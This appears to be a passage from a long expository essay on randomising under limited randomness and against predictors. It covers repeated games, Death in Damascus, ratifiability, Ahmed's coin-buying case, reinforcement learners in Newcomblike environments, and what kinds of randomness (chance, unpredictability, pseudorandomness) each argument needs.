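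Suppose the column player has 80 flips for 100 rounds. However he uses them, they can produce at most 2 to the power 80 different ways of playing. The row player, who knows his strategy but not his flips, can list all of these, and in each round she bets on the side that most of the remaining possibilities would show. She will probably win if the majority is large. If the possibilities are evenly divided, she may lose, but his move will eliminate half of them. Budinich and Fortnow show that her expected winnings in a round plus the information she gains, measured in flips, total at least 1. Over 100 rounds the total is at least 100, and she can learn at most 80 flips' worth of information, so her expected winnings are at least 20, or 0.2 a round.

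More generally, a player with (1 − γ)n flips can lose an average of γ a round to such an opponent. So the n-round game has a γ-equilibrium if and only if both players have at least (1 − γ)n flips. They can reach one by using all their flips at the start and following a fixed pattern afterwards, since neither can gain more than 1 in each of the remaining γn rounds. Players who care less about later rounds need fewer flips. If each round matters 90 per cent as much as the one before, flipping for the first 66 rounds keeps the total possible gain below 0.01, even if the game never ends.

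A player who is short of randomness should concentrate it in some rounds rather than spread it evenly over all of them. Entropy measures the unpredictability of a draw in fair coin flips. A fair coin has an entropy of 1, a definite action has 0, and the equilibrium mixture for the row player in uneven matching pennies, heads one time in three, has about 0.92. Suppose she plays the game repeatedly and has an average of only 0.46 per round, half of what that mixture requires. If she uses the same mixture in every round, the best she can do is show heads about 10 per cent of the time, which guarantees her 0.19. If she instead uses the equilibrium mixture in half of the rounds and a definite action in the others, which guarantees her nothing in those rounds, her guaranteed average is 0.33.

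Abraham Neyman and Daijiro Okada showed in 2000 that, in any repeated zero-sum game, no strategy does better in the long run than the best such division of rounds. Valizadeh and Gohari (2017), in *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy*, rederive the long-run value by a different method and also solve the case of a team whose members can randomise privately but have no shared source of randomness to coordinate with. Valizadeh and Gohari (2019) study how quickly the value of a finitely repeated game approaches the long-run value as the number of rounds grows.

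Players need fresh randomness in every round because their interests conflict. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extends Budinich and Fortnow's result to every two-player zero-sum game that requires mixing. By the minimax theorem, neither player can threaten the other with less than the equilibrium payoff. Nothing therefore deters a player from exploiting a predictable move, so each round has to be in equilibrium by itself.

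When players can threaten each other, one coin flip may be enough for any number of rounds. Hubáček and colleagues add two actions to matching pennies, "cooperate" and "punish". If both players cooperate, they get 3 each, and a player who shows heads or tails against a cooperator gets 6. Punishing lowers the other player's payoff to −3 or less. The only equilibrium of a single round is still to show heads or tails with equal probability, for an expected payoff of 0. But in a game of n rounds, the players can cooperate until the last round and flip a coin only then, each threatening to punish any earlier deviation for the rest of the game. Deviating gains 3 once and loses at least 3 afterwards, so neither player has a reason to deviate.

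However, a player would rather not carry out the threat, because punishing also lowers the punisher's own payoff by at least 3 a round. Hubáček and colleagues acknowledge that Nash equilibrium allows empty threats. If players must be willing to do what they threaten, reasoning backwards from the last round leads them to flip a coin in every round after all, because this game has only one single-round equilibrium. Games avoid the problem if they have several single-round equilibria and each player's payoff differs between them, since a player can then credibly threaten to move to the equilibrium that the other likes less.

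*Playing repeated games with sublinear randomness* (2023) completes this line of work by identifying exactly which repeated games have equilibria that need only a constant amount of randomness. It also proves that in all other repeated games, every equilibrium requires at least one player to use an amount of randomness proportional to the number of rounds.

All these lower bounds assume an opponent with unlimited computing power. To exploit a column player with 80 flips, the row player may have to consider about a million billion billion possibilities, more than any real opponent could. Budinich and Fortnow show that if both players must choose their moves in a reasonable time, a small number of flips can support an approximate equilibrium of a very long game, but only if functions exist that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe that they do, though nobody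 has proved it.

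## Randomising when a predictor anticipates the choice

A player who does not have enough coin flips to randomise fully becomes predictable, and a capable opponent can profit by working out her next move. Decision theorists have studied a more extreme case, in which somebody has already predicted an agent's choice and acted on the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, CDT consistently recommends taking both boxes, however likely the opaque one is to be full. But in some problems the better act depends on what the predictor expected, and every decision the agent reaches gives her a reason to reverse it. Several philosophers have suggested that she should randomise, as players do in matching pennies, but whether this helps depends on what the predictor can foresee.

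### Death in Damascus

The standard example comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo. Death finds him there the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo. In the version Gibbard and Harper discuss, Death works from an appointment book, and a person dies only if the book correctly names the city he will be in. Death fills in the book beforehand, using very reliable predictions, and cannot change it.

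Suppose an agent in this position values survival at 10 and death at 0.

| | Book names Damascus | Book names Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

Let b be the probability she gives to the book naming Damascus. Under CDT, staying is worth 10(1 − b) and leaving is worth 10b. If b is 0.3, staying is worth 7 and leaving 3, so she should stay. But once she has decided to stay, she has to consider that Death may have foreseen it. If his forecasts are right 99 per cent of the time, b rises to 0.99, so staying is now worth 0.1 and leaving 9.9. If she decides to leave instead, b falls to 0.01, so staying is worth 9.9 and leaving 0.1.

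The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called an option ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent supposes that she has chosen it. Under CDT, neither city is ratifiable. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, because even if the agent concludes from her decision that the opaque box is empty, she is still better off taking the $1,000.

EDT gives a stable answer in the Damascus case. Each city is worth 0.1 given that she goes there, so she may choose either. If staying had a small extra benefit, such as a chance to visit her mother, EDT would recommend staying, while a CDT agent would still want to leave as soon as she had decided to stay. Some critics have counted this in EDT's favour.

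### Tossing a coin against Death

In *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, Harper (1986), who supplied the example of the mother, treats the problem as a zero-sum game between the agent and Death. The agent may choose a mixed act, a mixed strategy that a single decision maker counts among her options. Harper assumes that Death can foresee which mixture she will choose but not the result of the draw.

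If she tosses a fair coin, she has an even chance of survival wherever Death goes, so the mixture is worth 5. If she has chosen the coin, she has no reason to think either city is more likely to be in the book. With b at 1/2, staying, leaving and every mixture are worth 5, so the fair coin is ratifiable. No other mixture is ratifiable. If she stayed with probability 0.6, for example, Death would wait for her in Damascus, and she would expect only 4 from the mixture but 10 from leaving for certain.

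Harper proposes that an agent should consider only her ratifiable options, if she has any, and choose the one with the highest expected utility under CDT. Without mixed acts, this rule can lead to terrible choices. In an example he takes from Brian Skyrms, a predictor has hidden money under three shells, and the agent may pick one shell and keep whatever is under it.

| Predicted choice | Under shell 1 | Under shell 2 | Under shell 3 |
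|---|---|---|---|
| Shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $100 |
| Shell 3 | $0 | $200 | $20 |

The only ratifiable pure act is to pick shell 1 and win ten cents. But a mixture that picks shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable. If the predictor's forecasts follow the same proportions and are independent of her draw, shells 2 and 3 are each worth about $73 to her.

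When no option is ratifiable, Harper calls the problem pathological and accepts that CDT gives no advice. He would call many more problems pathological if agents could not randomise, or if predictors could foresee the result of the randomisation.

The fair coin is ratifiable only because every other option ties with it, so the indifference puzzle arises against Death as it does against an ordinary opponent.

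### Deliberation that ends in balance

Skyrms also developed a model in which the agent deliberates in steps instead of choosing a mixture. At each step, she has a probability for each act she might perform. She calculates the expected utility of each act, then averages these utilities, weighted by her probabilities, to get the expected utility of her present indecision. She then raises her probability somewhat for any act that is better than this average, revises her beliefs about what the predictor foresaw, and calculates again.

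Harper gives one of Skyrms's rules. Let G(A) be the amount by which act A is better than her present state, or zero if it is no better. Her new probability for A is

[k × P(A) + G(A)] / [k + ΣG],

where ΣG is the sum of these gains over all the acts, and k measures how cautiously she deliberates. When k is 1, this is the adjustment rule from Nash's 1951 proof.

Suppose that in Death in Damascus she initially gives staying a probability of 0.4 and thinks Death's forecasts are perfect, so b is also 0.4. Staying is worth 6, leaving 4, and her present state 4.8. If k is 10, the rule raises her probability of staying to about 0.46. Staying now has less of an advantage, so the next step raises it only to about 0.48. Her probability approaches 1/2 but does not pass it, because at 1/2 neither city is better than her present state.

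If such an agent had to act at that point, where she went would depend on her own tendencies. Her reasoning would have led to her "becoming a chance device", in Harper's phrase, so she would not need a coin to randomise.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, uses the model to defend the principle that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. His main example is Andy Egan's case of Johnny, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Johnny values a world without them at 10, his own death at −100 and not pressing at 0. He thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that he is a psychopath, so pressing is worth 8.9. But he also thinks that anyone who presses is 90 per cent likely to be a psychopath, and that anyone who doesn't press is certainly not one. Once he decides to press, pressing is worth −89. If he deliberates in Skyrms's way, he ends up about 10 per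 cent confident that he will press. His chance of being a psychopath is then one in eleven, which makes pressing and not pressing both worth 0.

Arntzenius tentatively identifies Johnny's mixed decision with these final probabilities. On his view, decision theory is used to evaluate an agent's beliefs about what she will do, not to determine which acts are rational. He admits that this is "odd, to say the least", but he finds it worse to interpret a mixed decision literally, as the use of a chance device, because people seldom have one that they can set to any probability and then obey. If they did, they would face a different problem, with infinitely many pure acts, one for each setting of the device.

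Arntzenius uses Brouwer's theorem, as Nash did, to prove that a balanced state exists if the agent has finitely many acts and adjusts her probabilities by a continuous rule. Under further strong assumptions, including that all players start with the same beliefs and know one another's adjustment rules, the balanced states in a game are exactly its Nash equilibria.

James Joyce reaches a similar view from different premises. The slides for Joyce (2009), *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, include the heading "Mixed Acts: No Panacea" and the example of an assassin considering whether to shoot a king. Killing him is worth 10, missing −10 and refraining 0. Thirty per cent of people like her have a brain lesion that would make them miss. The lesion also makes them bolder, so 70 per cent of those with it shoot, compared with 10 per cent of those without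 it.

At first, shooting is worth 4 to the assassin. If she decides to shoot, the chance that she has the lesion rises to 75 per cent and shooting is worth −5. If she decides to refrain, the chance falls to 12.5 per cent and shooting is worth 7.5. Neither act is ratifiable. Tossing a coin gives her no evidence about her brain, so the chance of a lesion stays at 30 per cent. The toss is then worth 2, and she would rather shoot for certain, which is worth 4. Deciding to toss a coin doesn't make her options equally good, as it does in Damascus, where an agent who decides to toss a fair coin comes to think the two cities equally likely.

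Joyce argues that CDT does not require her to act on her first calculation. She should use all her available evidence about what her acts would cause, including evidence about what she is likely to do, and she should be confident that she will do whatever is best. She can meet both requirements only when she thinks the chance of a lesion is 1/2, because shooting and refraining are then equally good. According to Joyce, she may then shoot, refrain, or mix the two in any proportion.

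Her probability of shooting at that point depends on how she revises her beliefs. It is 0.6 if she holds fixed how likely shooters and non-shooters are to have the lesion, and 0.4 if she holds fixed how likely people with and without the lesion are to shoot. Joyce leans towards the second approach but says he has no principled argument against the first. This would be a serious gap in a theory of which mixture she should use, but it matters less if the probabilities only describe how strongly she is inclined to shoot.

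Joyce compares this balanced state to Aumann's reading of mixed strategies as beliefs, but acknowledges that here there is no other player to hold those beliefs. Being perfectly balanced between the cities also does not protect an agent in Damascus, because she still has to end up in one of them, and she dies if Death foresaw which.

### Predictors who foresee the result of the draw

Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that several of these authors miscalculate the value of a mixed act. Some predictors foresee only an agent's probabilities, as Death does in Harper's treatment. Others foresee the act she will perform, even if a random draw selects it. Plommer argues that mixing produces a ratifiable option only against the first kind of predictor.

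In his example, a game show host predicts which of two boxes a contestant will open and puts $100 in the other. She may open only one box, and gets an extra $10 if she opens box A. Suppose she opens A with probability 11/20 and B with probability 9/20.

If the host foresees only her probabilities, she may be able to settle on this mixture. Plommer supposes that the host puts the money in B if he expects her to choose A with a probability above 11/20, and in A if he expects a probability below 11/20. If he expects exactly 11/20, he draws lots, putting the money in A with probability 9/20. Box A is then worth 9/20 × 110 + 11/20 × 10 = 55 to her, and B is worth 11/20 × 100 = 55. The mixture is also worth 55, so she has no reason to change her mind.

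If the host foresees which box she will open, the $100 is always in the other one. Her mixture then gets her $10 when it selects A and nothing when it selects B, for an average of $5.50. Yet while she expects to use this mixture, she thinks the $100 is in B with probability 11/20, so opening either box for certain looks worth $55. Changing the probabilities doesn't remove the problem. If she opens A with probability p, the mixture is worth 10p dollars, while opening A for certain looks worth 110 − 100p and opening B for certain looks worth 100p. At least one of these is higher than 10p for every value of p.

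The mistake is to assume that a mixture's value is the average of the values the pure acts have when she expects to mix. Plommer illustrates this with two brothers from an animal shelter, Tom and Tim, who are equally likely to be cats or dogs. An even bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is an even bet that he is a dog. But someone who must bet that Tim is a dog if Tom turns out to be a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom turns out to be a dog, is certain to lose, because the brothers belong to the same species. Using a draw to choose a bet is equally bad when a predictor foresees the result.

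When the link between acts and states stays the same whether or not the agent mixes, the correct value of choosing A with probability p and B otherwise is

p × U(A, given that she does A) + (1 − p) × U(B, given that she does B).

Plommer proves that if neither of two pure acts is ratifiable, no mixture of them is ratifiable under this condition. The formula reduces the value of the mixture in the shells case from about $73 to about $13. It gives Johnny's mixture a value of about −9, because if he does press the button he is still 90 per cent likely to be a psychopath.

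An independent draw is therefore incompatible with a perfect forecast of the result. If the contestant's draw were independent of the money's location, her chance of opening B and finding $100 would be 9/20 × 11/20, or nearly one in four. But she is certain that the host has put the money in the box she won't open. The draw is neither independent nor unpredictable, so two of the six claims that make up perfect randomisation fail.

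Plommer thinks Death must foresee the act itself, because the story's point is that nobody can cheat him, and a coin would otherwise give the man an even chance. Harper explicitly assumes that Death doesn't foresee the act itself. David Wallace, who defended mixed decisions in 2010, recommended choosing at random if Death is only a very good predictor, but in a passage Plommer quotes, he was less sure about a Death whose powers amount to "actual prophecy". The value of tossing a coin depends on Death's powers, which the story doesn't specify.

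Johnny's case is harder to settle. A critic might say that Johnny's choice to roll a die is evidence about his mental health, but that the number he rolls is no further evidence. Plommer replies that if rolling a die could break the link between pressing and psychopathy, the problem's stated probabilities would no longer hold, and that he is free to stipulate a case in which they do. Such a stipulation is easy to understand for a prophet but strange for a die, which would have to land on "press" more often when a psychopath rolls it.

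Plommer accepts Joyce's account of what the agent should believe at the end of deliberation, but not his claim that she may mix as she likes. If the predictor foresees the act, the agent finds each pure act better than any mixture. Since no option is ratifiable, Plommer concludes that ratifiability cannot be a requirement of rational choice. That leaves him without an explanation of how the agent acts. If Johnny sees his hand moving towards the button, he becomes more confident that he will press it, and then he wants to stop. He has to carry out a decision that he now thinks is a mistake. This is harder than what the absent-minded driver has to do, since she is merely indifferent about following her plan.

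### Paying for a coin

In *Dicing with Death* (2014), Arif Ahmed argues that CDT fails in a case where randomising costs money. A merchant in Damascus offers, for a small fee Δ, to toss a fair coin that will decide where the agent goes. Death can foresee all her choices, including whether she accepts the offer, but not how the coin will land.

| | Book names Damascus | Book names Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
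| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |
| Buy the coin toss | 5 − Δ | 5 − Δ |

EDT recommends buying the toss because it raises her chance of survival from almost nothing to one half, but CDT never recommends it. On CDT's calculation, staying is worth 10(1 − b) and leaving is worth 10b. These add up to 10, so at least one of them is worth 5 or more, while the toss is worth only 5 − Δ. This holds for any b and any fee above zero. Ahmed takes it as obvious that the agent should pay, and concludes that CDT is wrong.

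The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replied in a blog post also titled *Dicing with death*. He points out that a CDT agent who thinks the problem through ends up evenly balanced between the two cities, rather than simply choosing the one that looks better. Something other than further reasoning must then break the tie, and from her point of view, whatever does so is a free chance device. Whether she needs the merchant's coin therefore depends on whether Death can foresee the result of the tie-break. The table compares the two theories on the assumption that CDT leaves the agent undecided.

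| What Death can foresee | CDT agent's average | EDT agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the coin | 5 | 5 − Δ |
| The coin but not the tie-break | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break but not the coin | 0 | 5 − Δ |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

If Death can't foresee the tie-break, the EDT agent does worse. Ahmed's objection depends on the combination in the third row, which Schwarz concedes is awkward. In that case, no act or state of indecision is stable. An undecided agent is certain to die, so either city looks better to her than staying undecided. If she leans towards one city, the other looks better. If she is certain to buy the toss, she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going straight to Aleppo looks better by the amount of the fee.

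Schwarz suggests that CDT might be silent here, or might need an extra rule for choosing among unstable states, in which case buying the toss would be best. To weaken the intuition that the agent should buy it, he asks the reader to imagine that the fee is the loss of both arms. An agent who is fairly sure she will buy the toss will also think that she could keep her arms and have the same chance of survival by walking to Aleppo. The example makes the CDT agent's reasoning easier to follow but doesn't improve her results, because if she does walk to Aleppo, Death will be there.

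Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, a dissertation from the London School of Economics, asks how Death could have the powers that Ahmed gives him. He might fit a statistical model to the agent's past behaviour, but she has never faced this choice before, so her past is a poor guide. He might instead simulate her reasoning, but the simulation would reach the same state of balance that she does and would not reveal which option she then picks. Lu therefore doubts that anyone could coherently believe she is in Ahmed's problem. If the agent can break the tie unpredictably for free, by an internal process or by tossing her own penny, she has no reason to pay a merchant.

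This objection is weaker than it looks, because a good enough simulation can include more than her reasoning. If some physical process in her brain breaks the tie, a sufficiently exact copy of her brain might break it the same way. The merchant's coin could still be unpredictable if it relied on a different source of chance.

Lu also argues that people feel the toss is worth buying because they confuse two situations. Suppose a goalkeeper saves 99 per cent of penalties by reading the kicker's movements. The kicker has a gadget that randomises her shot and leaves a small scar on her hand. She should use it, because the goalkeeper will then have nothing to read. Suppose instead that the goalkeeper decides which way to dive as soon as she steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that she should not use the gadget in this case, because it can't affect what he has already decided,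 and that Ahmed's Death is like this second goalkeeper.

A supporter of EDT can accept the comparison and draw the opposite conclusion. If the second goalkeeper saves 99 per cent of ordinary shots but only half of randomised ones, kickers who accept the scar will score far more often than those who don't. Lu grants that causal decision theorists do badly in Ahmed's problem, but blames this on the strange situation rather than on their theory. The same dispute arises over Newcomb's problem, and the option of tossing a coin doesn't resolve it.

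### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer construct a case in which the agent can opt out. A seller offers two boxes for 1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The seller has already put 3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time.

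The seller never predicts that the buyer will take both boxes, so at least one of them contains 3. The probabilities that each box is full therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Under CDT, that box is worth at least 1.5, and CDT recommends buying it for an expected gain of at least 0.5. But a box the buyer takes is full only when the seller predicted wrongly, which happens one time in four. The buyer therefore pays 1 for a box worth 0.75 on average, and loses an average of 0.25 per purchase.

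If the buyer chooses between the boxes by tossing a fair coin, and the seller can't predict the toss, the box he takes will be full at least half the time and he will gain at least 0.5 on average. CDT permits this but doesn't require it, because a buyer who thinks each box equally likely to be full expects the same 0.5 whether he tosses a coin or follows a whim. If the seller can predict his whims, however, he will lose money by following them. If the coin costs anything, he shouldn't use it under CDT, for the same reason as in Ahmed's problem.

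Dmitri Gallow describes a similar trap in a comment on Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*. An agent chooses one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one, with A following C. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box he expects her to end up with, $100 in the next one, and a bill for $100 in the one after that. Suppose she has taken A. If he expected her to keep it, A is empty and B contains $100. If he expected her to exchange it, A contains a bill for $100 and B is empty. Either way B is worth $100 more than A, so CDT tells her to pay the $60. But the predictor foresaw that she would end up with B, so it is empty.

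Schwarz replies that this depends on whether the predictor can foresee how she makes her first choice. If she chooses at random and he can't foresee the result, his three possible predictions are equally likely and every box is worth nothing on average, so she should keep the one she has. Randomising saves her $60. If he can foresee the result, Schwarz agrees that CDT tells her to pay.

### Problems that penalise randomising

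Some problems involving predictors include a rule against randomising. When Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophers in 1969, he specified that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to randomise deliberately.

Without this rule, some predictors would be easy to exploit. Suppose the predictor foresees only the agent's probabilities, and fills the opaque box if she is more likely than not to take it alone. If she takes only the opaque box with probability 0.51, and otherwise takes both, it will always be full. She averages $1,000,490, compared with $1,000,000 if she always takes only the opaque box. EDT would therefore recommend the mixture, and the problem would no longer be a choice between one box and two. Under Nozick's rule, the same mixture averages $490. CDT recommends taking both boxes with or without the rule, since randomising would only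 make her sometimes leave the $1,000 behind.

A decision problem can assign bad outcomes to mixtures, just as it can to any other option, even if it seems unfair to penalise a particular way of choosing. Joyce mentions such penalties as a further reason not to rely on mixed acts. He also points out that an agent can often ignore the result of the randomising device, so the predictor may have to consider whether she will act on it.

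Arntzenius considers a predictor who pays an agent only if her final probabilities are not all 0 or 1. This predictor treats a probability of exactly 1 differently from one a billionth lower, and such a sudden jump can leave the agent with no balanced state. Arntzenius argues that no physical system could detect such a small difference, because the laws of nature are plausibly continuous. A penalty that grows smoothly as she mixes more evenly would avoid the jump.

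Smoothness ensures that a stable option exists, but that option may be bad. Suppose Death can be in both cities at once, and the probability that he will be rises steadily as he expects the agent to mix more evenly, reaching 1 if he expects her to toss a fair coin. Once she supposes that she has decided to toss a fair coin, she expects to die wherever she goes. Tossing it is therefore still ratifiable, even though it is worth 0.

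If the problem leaves out mixed acts, Harper's solution is not available. Lu complains that Ahmed secretly denies his agent any mixture except the one she has to pay for. Piccione and Rubinstein's remark that random elements are not obviously available applies here too. A theory of rational choice should cover agents who can't randomise or who have to pay to do so. In these problems, CDT either gives no stable recommendation or recommends an act that predictably does badly.

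Schwarz gives an example in which having the option to randomise goes with a worse result, even without a penalty. An agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a second box, which is empty. A predictor has put $100 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one. He can foresee her choice, including a choice to toss a coin, but not how the coin lands. After choosing, she bets on whether he correctly predicted how many boxes she took. If she bets that he was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that he was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25.

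If she makes the two choices one at a time, she can take only the opaque box and then bet that he was right, for a total of $125. Schwarz argues that the best version of CDT recommends this, because when several options are ratifiable she should pick the one that leaves her best off. But suppose she has to choose a complete plan at the start. If she plans to take one box and bet that he was right, she expects the box to be full, so taking both boxes and betting that he was wrong looks better, at $175. The only ratifiable plan is to toss the coin and bet that he was wrong. If the box is equally likely to be full or empty when she tosses, this plan earns her $75 on average. She does worse with more control over her future choices, because a predictor who expects her to randomise is less likely to have filled the box.

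### Agents that learn by trial and error

All these agents reason about the predictor, but a program that only learns from experience may also face one. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse study agents that estimate the average reward from each action and come to prefer the actions with the highest estimates. The outcome may depend on both the agent's action and its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. In that case, the environment acts like a predictor who foresees these probabilities but not which action the agent will take each time.

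Bell and colleagues prove that these agents can settle only on a ratifiable policy, in which every action the agent continues to use is best given the policy itself. Suppose a learner faces Death every day, keeps its records even when Death finds it, and stays in Damascus 60 per cent of the time. If Death goes to each city as often as the learner does, staying succeeds on 40 per cent of the days the learner tries it, and leaving succeeds on 60 per cent. The learner will shift towards leaving, and can settle only when it stays and leaves equally often, because the two then succeed equally often. The rewards push it in the same direction as Skyrms's rule, even though it has no concept of ratifiability.

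The ratifiable policy may be a poor one. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability that the learner takes only that box. Under any given policy, the box is equally likely to be full whichever action the learner draws, so taking both boxes earns $1,000 more on average. The learner therefore takes both more and more often, and the box is full less and less often. Always taking only the opaque box would earn the learner $1,000,000 each time, but it can't settle on that policy because it would earn more whenever it experimented with taking both.

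A ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards vary continuously with the agent's probabilities. But Bell and colleagues also find environments in which a learner normally can't settle on the ratifiable policy, and so doesn't settle on any policy. Nash's existence theorem similarly proves that an equilibrium exists, but not that players will learn to play it.

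## What kind of randomness is needed, and whether drawing lots is choosing

Tossing a coin gives the man in Damascus an even chance of survival if Death can't predict the result, and almost none if he can. The coin might be the same in both cases, so calling it random doesn't settle whether it will help him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* distinguishes between happening haphazardly, happening unpredictably and happening by chance, although people ordinarily use "random" and "chancy" more or less interchangeably. Different arguments for randomising rely on different properties, and none of them needs chance for its own sake.

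### Five properties of a random draw

Objective chance is physical probability, which doesn't depend on what anyone knows. A radioactive atom with a one in three chance of decaying in the next minute has that chance whoever is watching. According to David Lewis's Principal Principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance* sets out, someone who knows the chance of an outcome, and nothing else relevant, should be exactly that confident that it will happen. An opponent who knows only that the row player's device has a one in three chance of heads therefore can't improve on that estimate. A prophet who has seen the result knows something else relevant, so the principle doesn't require him to match his confidence to the chance.

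Unpredictability depends on who is predicting. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, proposes that randomness is a special case of unpredictability, which makes randomness depend partly on what an observer can know. A draw may also be independent of the state of the world, meaning that its result is unrelated to whatever determines how good each act would be. It may also have stable long-run frequencies. A player who strictly alternates heads and tails produces stable frequencies, but anyone who watches her for a few rounds can predict her next choice.

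The last property, incompressibility, belongs to a sequence, not to the process that produced it. In an article for Stanford's alumni magazine, Icard describes the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, in which an object is random to the extent that it has no short description. Tossing a fair coin nearly always produces a sequence with no short description, because fewer than one in a thousand sequences of a given length have a description more than ten binary digits shorter than themselves. But a fair coin can also produce a compressible sequence, such as a hundred heads in a row, and a printed table of random digits is hard to compress even though anyone with a copy can look up the next digit.

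### Using π as a coin

Suppose the row player in uneven matching pennies has no coin and takes her choices from the decimal digits of π. She shows heads on a 1, 2 or 3, tails on a 4 to 9, and skips the zeros. The first hundred decimals give her 92 plays, of which 31, or 33.7 per cent, are heads. This is very close to the equilibrium frequency.

These digits don't come from chance, and the sequence is easy to compress because a short program can print as much of it as anyone wants. The frequencies look right in the stretches computed so far, but nobody has proved that they stay right forever. If the column player doesn't know her rule and his choices are unrelated to π, she can expect about 2/3 a round, as she would with a die. If he knows the rule, he shows the opposite side every time and she wins nothing.

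He may also know that she uses the digits of π but not where she started. If she picked a starting point among the first million digits, he can rule out those that don't fit her plays so far, and after about thirty plays there will usually be only one left. Her starting point contains only about as much information as twenty coin flips, and each play reveals most of one flip's worth.

The players' choices can fail to be independent even if neither player predicts the other's. If both happen to use the same rule and start at the same digit, their pennies always match, and she wins 4/3 on average instead of 2/3.

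### What each argument needs

A player who wants protection needs a draw that her actual opponent can't predict. A random draw would protect her against anyone who learned only the probabilities, but a deterministic rule protects her equally well for as long as her opponent doesn't know it.

An agent who wants to escape a predictor needs the draw to be independent of the forecast. In Ahmed's story, as Lu retells it, the merchant claims that his coin is truly indeterministic and that even Death can't predict it. Only the second claim matters to the agent, because a prophet could foresee an indeterministic toss, and a less gifted Death could fail to foresee a deterministic one if he didn't know how hard the merchant would flip. Lu also points out that decision theory evaluates a choice from the agent's own point of view. If the offer were a scam and she had no way of knowing, CDT and EDT would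 each recommend the same choice as before, even though a predictable coin wouldn't help her escape.

The absent-minded driver has no opponent, so her tosses need not be secret. She could let a passenger see every toss, or announce the results in advance, provided that she forgot them. She needs the right frequency at each junction without keeping a record. The digits of π would not help, because she would have to remember which digit she had reached, and if she could do that she would know which junction she was at.

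A clock would serve her better. Suppose she continues whenever the second hand is in the first two thirds of the dial. If the time between the junctions varies enough, the two readings are nearly independent and she averages about 4/3. If the drive between them takes exactly a minute, the readings are identical, so she never gets home and averages 2/3. If it takes exactly 20 seconds, she averages 5/3, more than independent draws can give her, because the clock then supplies some of the information she has forgotten.

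Icard describes an experiment in which each pigeon pecked a left or a right key and earned more food the more evenly it produced every possible run of a given length. Here too, unpredictability itself earned nothing. The best fixed pattern is to alternate keys for single pecks, and to peck left, left, right, right for pairs. The pigeons learned both. For runs of three, the shortest repeating pattern that includes every run has eight pecks (LLLRLRRR) and produces each run exactly once. None of the birds found it. Almost all ended up pecking in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from coin tossing, which balances the runs approximately and requires no memory.

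In a medical trial, the assignment of treatments has to be unrelated to the patients' health. The digits of π meet this condition, but a researcher using them could still choose a starting digit that suited her. If she prevents this by announcing the rule before anyone enrols, doctors who know that the next patient will get the placebo may hold back someone they want treated. The rule therefore has to be out of her control and hidden from the doctors.

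| Purpose of the draw | What it requires | Whether the digits of π are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against an opponent | He can't predict it | Only while he doesn't know the rule |
| Escape from a predictor | It is independent of the forecast | Only if the predictor didn't foresee the rule |
| Help for a limited memory | The right frequencies with no record to keep | No, because the agent has to keep her place |
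| Assignment in an experiment | It is unrelated to the participants' traits | Yes, if nobody can exploit the rule |

### Pseudorandom sequences

The weakness of π as a coin is that it contains no secret. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that starts from a short secret, called the seed, and stretches it into a sequence that no observer with limited computing power can distinguish from coin flips. Let G be the program, and suppose its seed consists of n fair flips. A test D is any program that reads a sequence, finishes in a reasonable time and either accepts or rejects. G is pseudorandom if, for every such test, the difference

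|P(D accepts the output of G) − P(D accepts real coin flips)|

shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n as the seed gets longer.

This definition also rules out prediction. If an opponent had a feasible way to guess the next flip correctly noticeably more than half the time, he could use it as a test by accepting the sequence whenever his guess was right. No such method exists if G is pseudorandom, so a player who replaces her coin with G loses almost nothing to any opponent who has to choose his moves in a reasonable time.

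An opponent with unlimited time could try every seed, but even 128 flips give far too many seeds for any real opponent to try. The sequence is highly compressible, because the program and the seed describe all of it, however long it is. A sequence therefore doesn't have to be incompressible to protect against realistic opponents, and the printed table of digits shows that incompressibility isn't sufficient either.

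Icard cites the computer scientist Salil Vadhan for the point that producing even pseudorandom bits takes significant resources, and quotes Donald Knuth's warning that "random numbers should not be generated with a method chosen at random". If a player makes up a complicated rule of her own, the results may still follow a pattern that she can't see because the rule is too complicated.

### Where an agent can find random bits

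Even if the world and the agent are both deterministic, she can still have nearly everything in the table. Her seed could be the timing of a keystroke in millionths of a second, which earlier events completely determined but her opponent never measured. From that she can compute a long sequence that has the right frequencies, is unrelated to anything she is betting on, and is too hard for him to predict. Determinism implies that the facts fix the result, but not that anyone has access to those facts or the time to calculate with them.

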